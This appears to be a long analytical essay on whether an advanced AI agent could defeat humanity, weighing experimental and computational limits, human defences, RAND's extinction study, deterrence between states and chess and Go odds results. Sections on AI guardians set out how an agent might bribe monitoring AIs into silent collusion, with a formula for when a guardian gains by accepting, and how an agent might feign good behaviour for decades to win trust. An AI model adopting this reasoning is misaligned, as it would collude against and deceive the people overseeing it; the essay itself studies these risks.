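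This reply succeeds against the general claim that nobody can control what they cannot predict. However, steering requires frequent observation and the means to intervene, and people would try to deny the agent both while steering events themselves. If the agent has to keep its preparations secret, it also can't make corrections that would reveal them.

### Facts that take time to learn

Thinking alone cannot settle which of two explanations is right when both fit everything seen so far, so Cohen's magic-box agent has to run an experiment with a sheet of paper. That experiment takes seconds, but finding out whether a drug causes harm after a year takes at least a year, however clever the researcher is.

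The effect on a whole project depends on how much of it consists of waiting. If a fraction *f* of the time goes on physical tests and an agent does everything else *s* times faster, the project as a whole speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{f + (1-f)/s}$$

MIRI imagines scientists who think ten thousand times faster than people. In a ten-year project that includes one year of tests, they would finish the other nine years' work in about eight hours. They would still have to wait a year for the tests, so the project would go only about ten times faster.

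A more intelligent agent could also choose better tests. Suppose that one of a thousand compounds has a useful effect, that any mixture containing it shows the effect, and that each test takes a month. Someone who tests the compounds one at a time will need about 500 tests on average, or some 42 years. An agent that tests half the remaining compounds together each time will need ten tests, or ten months. With ten laboratories, it could design all ten mixtures in advance and finish in one month.

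Intelligence can save an enormous amount of time, and critics who picture the agent repeating human trial and error underestimate it. But intelligence cannot shorten an experiment that takes a month, and a yes-or-no test can at best halve the possibilities. The agent also needs laboratories. Amodei suggests that an AI biologist could control lab robots or tell people which experiments to run, but both require the cooperation of whoever owns the laboratory.

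The reply that people face the same limits is weaker here than it was for the weather. People already have working armies and power stations. An agent that wants to defeat them with a new technology has to test it first, while people can defend themselves with what they have.

The delay caused by experiments matters much less if the agent doesn't need a new technology. It can test a cyberattack on its own copy of the target program in seconds, and it can buy or steal weapons that someone else has already tested. The need for experiments is a serious objection to the idea that two hundred years of thinking would give an agent two hundred years' worth of new weapons, but a weak objection to the idea that an agent could win through hacking, bribery or existing weapons.

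### Problems that stay hard for any reasoner

The agent might have all the facts about some problems and still be unable to solve them. Suppose it wants the best schedule for a set of operations, and each extra operation doubles the work of finding that schedule. A computer a million times faster could then handle only about 20 more operations in the same time, because doubling 20 times is roughly a millionfold increase. Most computer scientists believe that many important planning problems have no fast exact solution, but nobody has proved it.

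The agent could usually settle for an approximate answer. The best-known problem of this type is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. Finding it can take an impractical amount of computing, but a standard method quickly finds a route that is at most 50% longer, provided that going directly from one city to another is never longer than making a detour. Other methods usually get much closer. An army would not lose a war just because its supply lorries took a route 2% longer than necessary.

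Some problems need an exact answer, such as finding the key that decrypts a message. But an attacker can often steal the key from someone who has written it down, so difficult mathematics protects a system only if the people who use it keep the key safe. Computational limits are easier for an agent to get around than the limits from chaos or experiment.

Barak and Edelman point out that checking a solution is often easier than finding one, so a less intelligent person may be able to verify an AI's work. They suggest that people could use short-term AI to write software with mathematical proofs that it is secure. If a proof and its assumptions are correct, even a highly intelligent attacker cannot find the kind of flaw the proof rules out, but the attacker can still try to exploit a careless employee.

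Barak and Edelman also use the theory of computation to question whether anything could surpass us as we surpass other animals. Once a computing system passes a fairly low threshold, it can in principle carry out any computation another system can, given enough time and memory. They suggest that people passed a similar threshold long ago, and that what a society can achieve now depends more on its total resources than on the cleverness of any one member.

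Time is the weak point in this argument. One of Karnofsky's copies might do 10¹³ operations a second. A person doing one operation a second with a pencil would need about 300,000 years to reproduce one second of its work. People could use computers instead, but then the outcome would depend on whose computers were faster and what programs they ran.

### Laws, institutions and opponents

Even an agent with a good plan has to carry it out in a society that can obstruct it. An AI may have a better plan for running a hospital, but the hospital has to buy the AI, change how its staff work and satisfy regulators. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes a long causal chain between improvements in AI and their effects on society. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) criticise writers who treat advanced AI as a universal solvent that will simply dissolve human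 institutions.

Grace offers corporations as a precedent. They pursue goals that differ from ours, seek power, and can do far more than any individual. The usual argument about AI seems to imply that corporations will destroy us, but people mostly keep them under control. One could answer that corporations are made of people, who may refuse to go along with a plan to disempower everyone. Grace replies that this premise should then be an explicit part of the argument about AI. The difference is real, because a group of AI copies would contain no human employees who might refuse. But the copies would still depend on human workers outside the group until they could maintain their own power supply and machinery.

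Kapoor and Narayanan themselves identify the main weakness in the objection. They point out in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) that criminals and other human attackers can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. The same is true of an agent acting for itself. A hospital's managers may take years to approve an AI that controls its ventilators, but an agent that breaks into the network doesn't need their approval. For attacks, their argument depends on whether new capabilities help defenders more than attackers, and on society's ability to limit the damage.

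Slow institutions are therefore no defence against a sudden attack, but they could still make it hard for the attacker to keep what it gained. An agent that seizes a power station needs fuel, spare parts and staff to run it, which normally depend on contracts, wages and trust.

The agent might also gain power through institutions by waiting for them to trust AI. dkalish expects profit and the rivalry between the United States and China to push people past many of the obstacles to using AI. *ai is not normal technology*, a critical post on LessWrong, grants Kapoor and Narayanan's point that adoption is slow where safety is critical, but argues that they understate how much AI will change. If hospitals, banks and armies take 20 years to trust AI with important decisions, an agent that cares about the next million years loses little by behaving well until they do. Grace imagines a future in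 which AI systems stay weak because people are suspicious of them, but she sees a constant risk that the systems will persuade people to hand over power. An agent that had spent 20 years earning people's trust would find them much easier to persuade.

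## The view that people with good defences would prevail

An agent that waits 20 years for people to trust it gives them that time to prepare. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks stories of AI takeover usually leave out this preparation. In *My response to AI 2027* (July 2025), he examines *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario by Kokotajlo and several co-authors. In its darker ending, American and Chinese AI systems jointly build a successor called Consensus-1. In 2030, Consensus-1 quietly infects almost everyone with engineered germs, triggers the germs with a chemical spray and sends drones to kill the survivors.

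In an essay that Kokotajlo (2025) shared on LessWrong as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Buterin objects that the leading AI in the AI 2027 scenario gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they were, even though medicine in the same scenario cures cancer and ageing by 2029.

### What the defenders would have by then

Buterin's most detailed example is biological. He lists defences that people are already developing. Filters, ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet lamps clean indoor air without anyone having to change their habits. Rapid tests could tell people within hours that they are infected, and sequencing equipment could detect unfamiliar viruses in the environment, so an epidemic would be hard to keep hidden. He guesses that cleaner air would cut transmission by a factor of 4, prompt warnings by a factor of 3, and a general boost to the immune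 system by a factor of 1.5, which multiply to 18. He puts the total reduction at perhaps 10- to 20-fold and thinks it would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles.

An outbreak dies out when each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. In a population without immunity, one measles patient infects roughly 12 to 18 others. An 18-fold reduction brings that number to between 0.7 and 1, but a tenfold reduction leaves it between 1.2 and 1.8, so measles keeps spreading. Measles is therefore a borderline case on Buterin's figures, and a designed germ might be more contagious.

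The defences also have to be almost everywhere. Suppose that a share *a* of all infections would happen in places where the full 18-fold protection works, and that the rest happen in places with none. If each patient would otherwise infect *R*₀ people, each now infects

$$R = R_0\left(1 - a + \frac{a}{18}\right)$$

For a disease with an *R*₀ of 6, this falls below 1 only when *a* exceeds 88%. Protecting offices and airports in rich countries would slow such a disease but not stop it.

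Buterin accepts that deployment on this scale looks unrealistic today. But he replies that *AI 2027* describes a world where the strongest AI can cover fields with factories and solar panels by 2030, and that the second-strongest AI in that world could fit lamps and filters in buildings. This is a fair reply to *AI 2027*, but it does not apply to an agent that attacked before such an industrial boom.

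In cybersecurity, Buterin expects advanced AI to favour the defender in the end, because developers can search their own software for flaws before they release it. How much this helps depends on how thorough the search is. If a program has 100 exploitable flaws and the defender's AI finds each one with a probability of 95%, the chance that it finds them all is only 0.6%, and a stronger attacker may need just one that it missed. If the AI finds each flaw with a probability of 99.9%, the chance that it finds them all rises to 90%.

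A defender can also make the attacker break through several layers. If each of four layers independently has a 40% chance of containing a flaw that the attacker can use, the chance of getting through all four is about 2.6%. This approach is probably more promising, since it does not require perfect software. However, the layers must not share a weakness, such as one careless administrator.

Buterin also doubts that a superhuman persuader could talk its way to power. He imagines people having loyal AI assistants that run on their own devices and point out manipulation as it happens. An assistant could be somewhat weaker than the persuader and still be useful, because people would no longer face the persuader alone. He thinks it may be enough to protect the politicians, officials and programmers whose decisions matter most, even if not everybody gets an assistant in time.

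All of these examples need a second AI that is close to the attacker in ability and works for people. That condition is hard to meet in the world of *AI 2027*, where AI would design the filters, the vaccines and the security software. If the best systems are allied with one another, they can supply defences that do not work, or delay supplying ones that do. The defenders also need control of some police, soldiers and factories, because air filters do not protect against drones. Buterin's argument shows that people can change an attacker's advantage by what they build beforehand, but not that they would have a loyal AI to help them build it.

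### Surviving and winning

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, studied whether an AI could kill everyone, setting aside whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it.

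The report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), considers three routes to extinction. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) calls the work wargames, but Vermeer describes an analysis of how an AI might exploit known threats, with no team defending humanity.

| Route | What RAND concluded | Main obstacle to extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Probably could not kill everyone, even with all of the world's 12,000-plus warheads | People are too numerous and dispersed, and some farmland would escape the radiation |
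| Engineered pathogens | A plausible extinction threat | Communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them |
| Changes to the atmosphere | Carbon dioxide would not be enough, but a few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases would | The AI would have to produce the gases on an industrial scale and evade international monitoring |

Killing the last few people is much harder than killing most of humanity. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 survivors, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 5,000 out of eight billion, a pathogen would have to kill about 99.99994%.

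The greenhouse gases avoid this problem because nobody can hide from the climate, but they would be difficult to release in secret. In 2018 Montzka and colleagues used air samples to report that unexplained emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas once common in refrigerators and foam, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year. An AI that released 300 megatons of gas over 20 years would emit more than a thousand times as much each year.

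Vermeer's team concluded that to cause human extinction, an AI would have to adopt it as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep going after society had collapsed. The team still thought it plausible that someone could create an AI that met all four conditions, perhaps unintentionally, so it had to qualify its original hypothesis. Vermeer calls extinction very hard to bring about but not impossible, and he opposes shutting down AI development to avoid it.

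These results are less reassuring about a contest than about extinction, because a reward-seeking agent could win without killing everyone or aiming to do so. The isolated communities that could save the species from a pandemic would not threaten the agent if they could not reach its machines. After a nuclear war, farmers near the poles might rebuild civilisation over several centuries, but they could not switch off a guarded data centre on another continent.

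But the agent would also need the other three things on RAND's list, and would have to keep its own electricity running. Even if the survivors were helpless, nuclear war would therefore be a poor weapon for an agent that still depended on human industry.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* makes a different objection, that an AI could take control first and kill people later. Once in control, the AI could order part of the population to kill the rest, or have a small group build weapons under a false pretext. It would have billions of years to finish. This is a good objection because the AI would not need a single devastating attack, and so would avoid most of the obstacles in the table. But the objection assumes that people would fail to stop the AI from taking control, which RAND did not study.

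### Setting AI to guard AI

Buterin's defences depend on a loyal AI, which many people hope to have. Developers might run several systems of similar strength and have some of them watch the others. The hosts of Hear This Idea asked Cohen about this, and he thinks it fails for every kind of guardian AI that seeks reward.

He dismisses guardians that are not much more advanced than people, saying they would make no strategic difference. This is too hasty, because thousands of tireless guardians with human-level skill could read logs, test software and check each other's findings. Karnofsky's argument about numbers applies as much to them as to attackers.

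Cohen is mainly concerned about guardians that are much smarter than we are and that plan for the long term. His first four assumptions apply to them, so they too would take over their reward channels if they were able to. He then imagines that a still more advanced agent offers to run some code that creates a helper, which will take over the world and give them all maximal reward forever. "This isn't complicated game theory", he says, because the guardians need only choose between yes and no. They would only have to keep quiet, not fight or contribute ideas. Adding another layer of guardians to watch them does not help, because the agent can make the same offer to every layer.

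If two agents are equally strong, Cohen expects them to cooperate with each other and exclude people, because much of what protects one agent's reward also protects the other's. For example, both would benefit from a system for deflecting comets, and sharing one would take far fewer resources from either agent than a war between them. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese systems make this kind of bargain when they agree to build Consensus-1 together.

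One of the hosts suggested giving one agent the goal of thwarting the other. Cohen replied that such a balance would be very unstable, and compared it to two people throwing basketballs at the same hoop from opposite sides, hoping the balls will collide above it every time. Sooner or later one of the players will slip. If the agents act mainly by showing text to people, an agent that persuades its audience that the other is out to get them gains a huge advantage, which ends the balance.

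He makes a similar criticism of AI safety via debate, a proposal by Irving and colleagues (2018) in which two systems argue opposite answers before a human judge. Each debater could gain by tricking the judge into running a program that takes over the world and settles the debate in its favour. The opponent might expose the trick, but people would hold many debates. If each has an independent 80% chance of ending safely, the chance that *n* of them all do is

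$$0.8^n$$

which is 11% for ten debates and about 1% for twenty. Cohen would prefer a method with a 20% chance of being safe every time to one with an independent 80% chance at each use.

The calculation is right, but it assumes that any failure is final. In ordinary rivalries, such as those between companies or political parties, one side often gains an advantage and the other recovers. If people could discard a debater caught cheating and start again, repeated small failures need not lead to a catastrophe. Cohen's conclusion follows only if a single failure would let an agent take over the world, which he agreed is hard to do.

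### Whether a guardian would take the offer

Cohen asks why a guardian would turn down everything it wants. One possible reason is that it does not believe the offer.

Let *p* be the chance that the takeover succeeds if the guardian keeps quiet, and *k* the chance that the agent then keeps its promise. The guardian counts rewards over *H* years. If it stays loyal, it expects people to keep it running for *T* years with an average reward of *g* on a scale from 0 to 1. If failure or betrayal would leave it with nothing, it does better to accept when

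$$p \times k \times H > g \times T$$

Suppose people will reward the guardian at 0.9 for the whole period it cares about, so that *T* equals *H*. It should then refuse even if the takeover is 95% likely to succeed and the agent is 90% likely to keep its word, because the product of those probabilities is about 0.86, which is less than 0.9.

Most AI systems are not so secure against replacement. Suppose the guardian expects people to replace it after two years, but counts rewards over a thousand. Loyalty is then worth 1.8 years of full reward, and the guardian should accept the offer if *p* times *k* is above 0.18%. Even an offer that is almost certainly a lie would be worth taking. Under these conditions Cohen's argument is very strong, and his critics cannot answer it just by saying that the agent might cheat.

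People could respond with an offer of their own, such as promising a loyal guardian that a small computer will go on giving it maximal reward after it retires. Keeping this promise would take few resources, but the guardian would have to believe that human institutions would honour it for centuries.

Similarly, the agent needs the guardians' silence only until it has won. After that, they are another danger to its reward. In Cohen's account, the agent will use huge amounts of energy to cut a one-in-a-million risk, so it has an obvious reason to remove a former guardian that might one day turn on it. The comet example shows why two equals would share, but a guardian much weaker than the agent cannot force it to share.

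Cohen's offer may answer this, because the guardian could inspect the helper's code before agreeing. Code that is certain to give every guardian its reward would be more convincing than a promise. But the guardian would have to understand a program written by something much more advanced than itself. If it could do that reliably, people with similar tools might also be able to check the agent's code.

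Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, treat this as a general difficulty. They divide failures in groups of AI systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and list commitment problems among the factors that increase the risk. The secret bargain that Cohen predicts is a case of collusion. AI systems that could not make binding promises would find the bargain harder to reach, but they could also end up in conflicts that harm everyone else.

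The number of guardians also matters, because the agent needs every one of them to stay silent. If each of 20 guardians had an independent 10% chance of reporting the offer, the chance that at least one would report it would be about 88%. Twenty copies of the same model would give much less protection, since they would probably all make the same decision. Guardians from different developers, with different training, would therefore be more useful. It would also help if people had agreed beforehand to believe a warning.

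### Guardians that do not seek reward over the long term

Cohen's argument does not apply to guardians that do not want what the agent offers. A guardian that cares only about its next five rewards, for example, would gain nothing from a promise about the next million years.

A short-sighted guardian has a different weakness. If the agent can reach the guardian's reward channel today, it can bribe the guardian immediately by setting its next five rewards to the maximum. The guardian would have no reason to care what happened afterwards. Its developers would still have to contest control of that channel with the agent, though keeping the agent out of it is easier than defending the whole world.

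*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* gives some reason to take such weaknesses seriously. Advanced models have already tampered with their reward in weak ways, in scenarios that researchers designed to allow it.

The paper, which Cohen co-wrote, proposes a guardian called Scientist AI. This system would develop theories to explain the data it receives and use them to answer questions, with an honest account of its uncertainty. It would have no goals of its own to pursue in the world, so it would have no use for a bribe. Before another system acted, Scientist AI could estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and a simple rule could block the action if the estimate was too high.

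A guardian such as Scientist AI might still be wrong. The agent could look for harmful actions that the guardian's theories classify as safe, and the guardian would have to predict the effects of plans that no person had thought of. The filter also works only on agents whose actions have to pass through it. A company could put Scientist AI between its own agent and the internet, but this would not stop another company's unfiltered agent.

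Cohen mentions another type of guardian that might have no motive for a takeover. A system trained only to imitate people, not to maximise reward, has an incentive to behave as they would. It would presumably be about as clever as the people it imitates, though developers could run many copies at higher speed. It would also copy human failings, including some people's willingness to take bribes.

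In Cohen's own forecast, up to 13 of the 48 points he gives to laws and other human action come from people using a dangerously advanced AI that violates at least one of his six assumptions to stop everyone else from deploying the dangerous kind. He therefore thinks an AI guardian could work, but doubts that anyone will get a safe one by telling an ordinary reward-seeking agent to guard.

### Deterrence between states

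Governments have armies, intelligence agencies and the legal power to close a data centre, so defending humanity as a whole would depend heavily on whether they worked together. The best-known proposal for getting rivals to restrain each other is mutual assured AI malfunction, which does not rely on trust. It comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang.

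The name "mutual assured AI malfunction" imitates mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other would retaliate. A state that saw a rival bidding for AI dominance would sabotage the project. It might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, and if these failed it could bomb the data centre or its power supply. Since each state knows that the others can do this, none has much to gain by racing ahead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that such a standoff already exists in an early form, and they want governments to make it more stable, for example by agreeing on clear steps of escalation and placing data centres away from cities.

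The main criticism is that sabotage has to happen in time. A nuclear attack is obvious, and a country can retaliate afterwards. To stop an AI project, its rivals have to recognise the dangerous stage before it has passed, and there is no agreed sign of it. If they have a 50% chance of noticing and a 60% chance that the sabotage then works, the project survives 70% of the time. A government might accept those odds if it thought success would bring world domination. The plan also encourages governments to bury or disperse their data centres, and a government that mistook an ordinary project for a dangerous one could start a war.

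The proposal would help mainly before a contest with an agent begins. It could discourage a government from rushing to build an agent that it does not know how to control. The preparations would also give states a list of targets and some practice in disabling them, which would be useful as long as the agent still depended on large data centres that everyone could find. If the agent had already copied itself to rented machines in 30 countries, bombing the original site would achieve little. An agent might also exploit the standoff by faking evidence that one state was about to strike another's computers.

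A formal agreement would avoid some of these dangers. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement is directly relevant to one of RAND's routes, although its effectiveness depends on each government keeping its own systems secure.

After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The next exchange is due by November. In its statement the following day, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*.

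The channel could be valuable if an agent were loose on machines in both countries, because each government could tell the other that it was not behind an attack. This would make it harder for the agent to set them against each other. But a warning helps only if the government receiving it is able and willing to act, and the channel does not commit either side to switching anything off.

Cohen thinks cooperation would have to go much further than it has. In a deliberately optimistic forecast, he gave China a 75% chance of passing a law against dangerous agents and the United States 60%. He gave only a 30% chance that every wealthy country where developers might want to live would pass one, and a 20% chance that governments would also enforce these laws successfully. A careless developer could build such an agent in a single country that refused, and other countries would then have to decide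 whether to use force against that country to stop it.

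## How far skill makes up for weaker resources

Governments that used force against an agent would start with nearly all the world's soldiers, factories and power stations, while the agent might start with little more than rented machines and great skill. Nobody has fought such a contest, but in many wars and games one side has had far fewer resources, and that side has sometimes won.

### Three models of an unequal contest

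The three simple formulas below illustrate how much the kind of contest affects how far skill can make up for weaker resources. They are not estimates, because nobody knows what numbers to use for an agent and humanity.

Chess organisations rate players with a system named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If one player's rating is *D* points higher than the other's, that player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

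$$E=\frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}}$$

A chess player rated 800 Elo points above an opponent has an expected score of about 0.99. Starting without some pieces reduces that lead. If playing without a knight reduces it by 600 points, the lead falls to 200 and the expected score to 0.76. If it reduces the lead by 1,000 points, the stronger player becomes the underdog, with an expected score of 0.24.

An extra knight in chess is worth more to a stronger player. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who values a knight at around 1,000 rating points when the weaker player is an international master (the title below grandmaster) and perhaps 600 when that player is a good amateur. For an average eight-year-old it may be worth only 50 points, because the child will soon lose a piece anyway. The value of an advantage in resources therefore depends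 on how well its owner can use it, and humanity's armies would be of little use if nobody could work out where to send them.

During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester modelled a battle in which every unit can fire at every enemy unit. If side *A* has *A* units that each destroy enemies at a rate α, and side *B* has *B* units that do so at a rate β, then

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=-\beta B,\qquad \frac{dB}{dt}=-\alpha A$$

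In a fight to the finish, side *A* wins if αA² is greater than βB², where A and B are the numbers of units on each side and α and β are their effectiveness per unit. Numbers are squared because each extra unit adds firepower and gives the enemy another target. A side outnumbered ten to one therefore needs units 100 times as effective to break even. Suppose an agent has 1,000 drones against 10,000. If each of its drones is 50 times as effective as an opposing drone, the agent loses them all and its opponents have about 7,100 left. If each is 150 times as effective, the agent wins with about 580 left.

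Most of humanity's advantage in this model comes from fighting together. If the agent could catch its opponents in ten separate groups of 1,000 and fight them one after another, a much smaller advantage, tenfold per drone, would be enough to break even.

The economist Gordon Tullock used a different function for contests over prizes such as government favours, where the weaker side always has some chance. If the agent has resources *X*, people have resources *Y*, and each unit of the agent's resources is *e* times as effective, then the agent's chance of winning is

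$$p=\frac{(eX)^r}{(eX)^r+Y^r}$$

The exponent *r* sets how reliably the stronger side wins. If *r* is 1, an agent with 1% of its opponents' resources wins about 9% of the time when it is ten times as effective as they are, and about 91% of the time when it is a thousand times as effective. These chances become 1% and 99% if *r* is 2, and 24% and 76% if *r* is a half.

Elo's formula is the same function as Tullock's, with an 800-point lead equivalent to being a hundred times as strong at an exponent of 1. In Lanchester's model, however, a side outnumbered a hundred to one needs a 10,000-fold advantage per unit to compensate. The agent with a 91% chance in Tullock's model always loses in Lanchester's, after destroying only about 5% of its opponents' force. An open battle is closer to Lanchester's model, while searching for software flaws or trying to win over a few officials is probably closer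 to Tullock's. A skilful agent would try to avoid open battle, so the outcome would depend heavily on whether people could force one.

### Chess with missing pieces

Chess players have long made unequal games interesting by playing with "odds", which means the stronger player starts with pieces missing. A self-described amateur called titotal, rated about 1100, used odds to test Robert Miles's comparison of people fighting an advanced AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster. Under Elo's formula, titotal had roughly one chance in 1.3 million in an even game against the chess engine Stockfish, which is rated about 3550.

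When the chess engine Stockfish played without its queen, titotal lost only one game in ten. When it played without two bishops, the results were about even. When it played without a rook, titotal lost about 20 games before drawing one and played about 30 more before winning one. titotal avoided gross blunders and exchanged pieces at every chance, because an extra queen counts for more on an emptier board and Stockfish needs pieces to set traps. titotal concluded that some imbalance will always be too large for intelligence to overcome.

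The principle still looks right, but engines can now overcome much larger handicaps than Stockfish did in this experiment. Stockfish chooses moves on the assumption that its opponent will reply well, which is a poor way to play a lost position against a person who probably won't. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that learned chess by playing against itself, now has versions built for odds games. According to Lichess, the free website that hosts them, these versions exploit human play by avoiding exchanges, even when this makes their position objectively worse, and by choosing unusual pawn structures that people have little experience with.

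Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) credits this specialised training with a tremendous improvement. In March 2024, the grandmaster David Navara easily beat a version that played without one of its knights and used an ordinary network. By December, a network trained for odds had heavily beaten Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost identical to Navara's. It also won 14 of 18 games against another grandmaster, Aleksandr Lenderman, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024). Hikaru Nakamura, then the world number two, later lost despite having an extra knight, a defeat that The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) called a demolition.

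Kaufman helps to run the odds versions on his home computers. He described Nakamura's matches with three different handicaps in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025). He also wrote Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), about slow games at rook odds, and Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), about a $300 prize for beating Leela when it gave up its queen in return for a knight. Including Benjamin's match, whose result appears in VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*, the main results are:

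| Opponent | Leela's handicap | Opponent's time | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navara, March 2024 | Knight | Fast games | 3–7 |
| Lenderman, 2024 | Knight | 15 minutes plus 10 seconds a move | 15–3 |
| Liang, December 2024 | Knight | Fast games | 9.5–4.5 |
| Benjamin, January 2025 | Knight | 60 minutes plus 30 seconds a move | 3.5–4.5 |
| Nakamura, 2025 | Knight | Blitz (a few minutes a game) | 14–2 |
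| Nakamura, 2025 | Rook | 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move | 9.5–4.5 |
| Nakamura, 2025 | Queen | Bullet (even faster than blitz) | Drawn match |
| 17 players up to international master, November 2025 | Rook | 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move | 22–9 |
| Jeffery Xiong, March 2026 | Queen for knight | 3 minutes plus 1 second a move | 14–20 |

Xiong won the prize only after several other grandmasters and nine international masters had failed to come out ahead. Someone who had watched only titotal's games would not have predicted these failures. People will probably underestimate what a more skilful opponent can do with few resources if they judge by watching one that has never practised for the task.

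In *Queen for Knight challenge*, the chess programmer Whittington (2026) objected that blitz games prove little because people make silly mistakes when they play so fast. Kaufman agreed that Leela's rating would be several hundred points lower with long time limits, and the results in Jerusalem support this. At rook odds, Leela had a performance rating of 2909 in blitz against some of the world's best grandmasters, but 2321 in the slow games against a weaker field.

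A chess engine can overcome a material disadvantage much more easily in fast games than in slow ones. Kaufman estimates that a slow game at rook odds would be fair for a player rated about 2400. By Elo's formula, a player rated 2700 with an extra rook would then score about 85% in slow games, but only about 23% in blitz. At queen odds, according to *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, a player rated about 2350 can break even in five-minute games, but with one minute and no added time it takes somebody of Nakamura's ability.

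Leela plays quickly in both fast and slow games, so only its opponents benefit from the extra time in slow ones. People would similarly have a better chance against an agent if the contest lasted months and they could consult each other before acting, so the agent would benefit from making them decide within minutes.

Even with plenty of time, people had to play very accurately to win with an extra rook. In Jerusalem, nobody won a game with an accuracy below 97%, measured by comparing their moves with Stockfish's, and some players lost with 90–92%. Leela Chess Zero found that Leela kept the position chaotic until its opponent overlooked something, then usually won through a series of its opponent's smaller errors. The five people who beat it found ways to simplify the position.

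Leela also becomes much less dangerous when it has few pieces. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, which collects results for 14 handicaps, includes a comment from someone who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess. This beginner beat Leela after about nine attempts when it played without its bishops and knights. The commenter thought that a superhuman search is much more powerful when it has many possibilities to search through. The post warns that its overall figures probably overstate Leela's strength, because people who start winning consistently tend to stop playing or choose a harder game.

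If this is right, skill does more to amplify an agent's resources than to replace them. An agent confined to one monitored server would have few resources to work with, however clever it was. An agent that millions of people consult, or that already runs part of a company, would have many more ways to complicate the contest.

Many players found it fairly easy to draw against the chess engine Leela because it generally allowed a repetition of moves while still far behind. People might also be content with a draw in which the agent was neither destroyed nor in control. But no rule would end the contest there, and the agent could keep looking for an opening.

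### Beating superhuman Go programs

In Go, people have exploited programs that play far better than they do. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of stones by surrounding them completely. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest program available to the public. The new program played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and could check how KataGo would respond to any position.

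Wang and colleagues' first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass when the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules, then passing too, which ended the game. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used only 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's. The researchers then blocked this trick and trained another attacker.

The new attacker lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then captured the whole ring. It won 95.7% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. Against the original KataGo, which lacked the block, it still won 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

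The attacker was otherwise a terrible Go player. KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker, yet the attacker beats KataGo. Elo's formula cannot describe this cycle, because it gives each player a single rating, which puts all the players in one order from weakest to strongest. Human experts also learned to use the ring attack without a computer's help and consistently beat several superhuman programs with it.

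KataGo's developer began adding positions from the ring attack to its training in December 2022. The resulting versions defended well against the original attacker, but further training produced attackers that beat them. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) continued this work with an attacker that won 65% of games against the strongest version from the end of 2023, when KataGo examined 4,096 positions a move. The paper also reports an unrelated weakness that led KataGo to give away two stones for nothing. The developer added examples of the new attacks to the training in February 2024. Another attacker beat the version from May 2024 in 56% of games, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions a move.

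Tseng and colleagues also tried stronger defences. For nine rounds, they alternated between training attackers and training KataGo to resist them. The final version almost always beat the attackers it had already met, but a new attacker won 81% of games against it at 512 positions a move. Training that attacker took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender. They also tried a different type of neural network for KataGo, but the ring attack still worked. People could easily handle all the variations that fooled KataGo.

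The attackers' win rates at high levels of search fell as the defences improved, so the training helped somewhat. The results concern programs from 2022 to 2024, and later ones may be harder to beat. The results still show that a system can be far better than people on average and have weaknesses that people can find, exploit and explain to one another. High capability alone is therefore not enough reason to believe that an agent would leave no openings.

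People would have some of the advantages that KataGo's attackers had. A developer that still has a copy of its agent can test it thousands of times, and the ring attack worked on programs that Wang and colleagues had never trained against, so testing even a related model might help. But KataGo's attackers could play complete games and see who won, and nobody can play out a complete war with an agent before fighting it. KataGo also could not change its play after losing, whereas a general agent might notice that it had been tricked and avoid the same mistake later.

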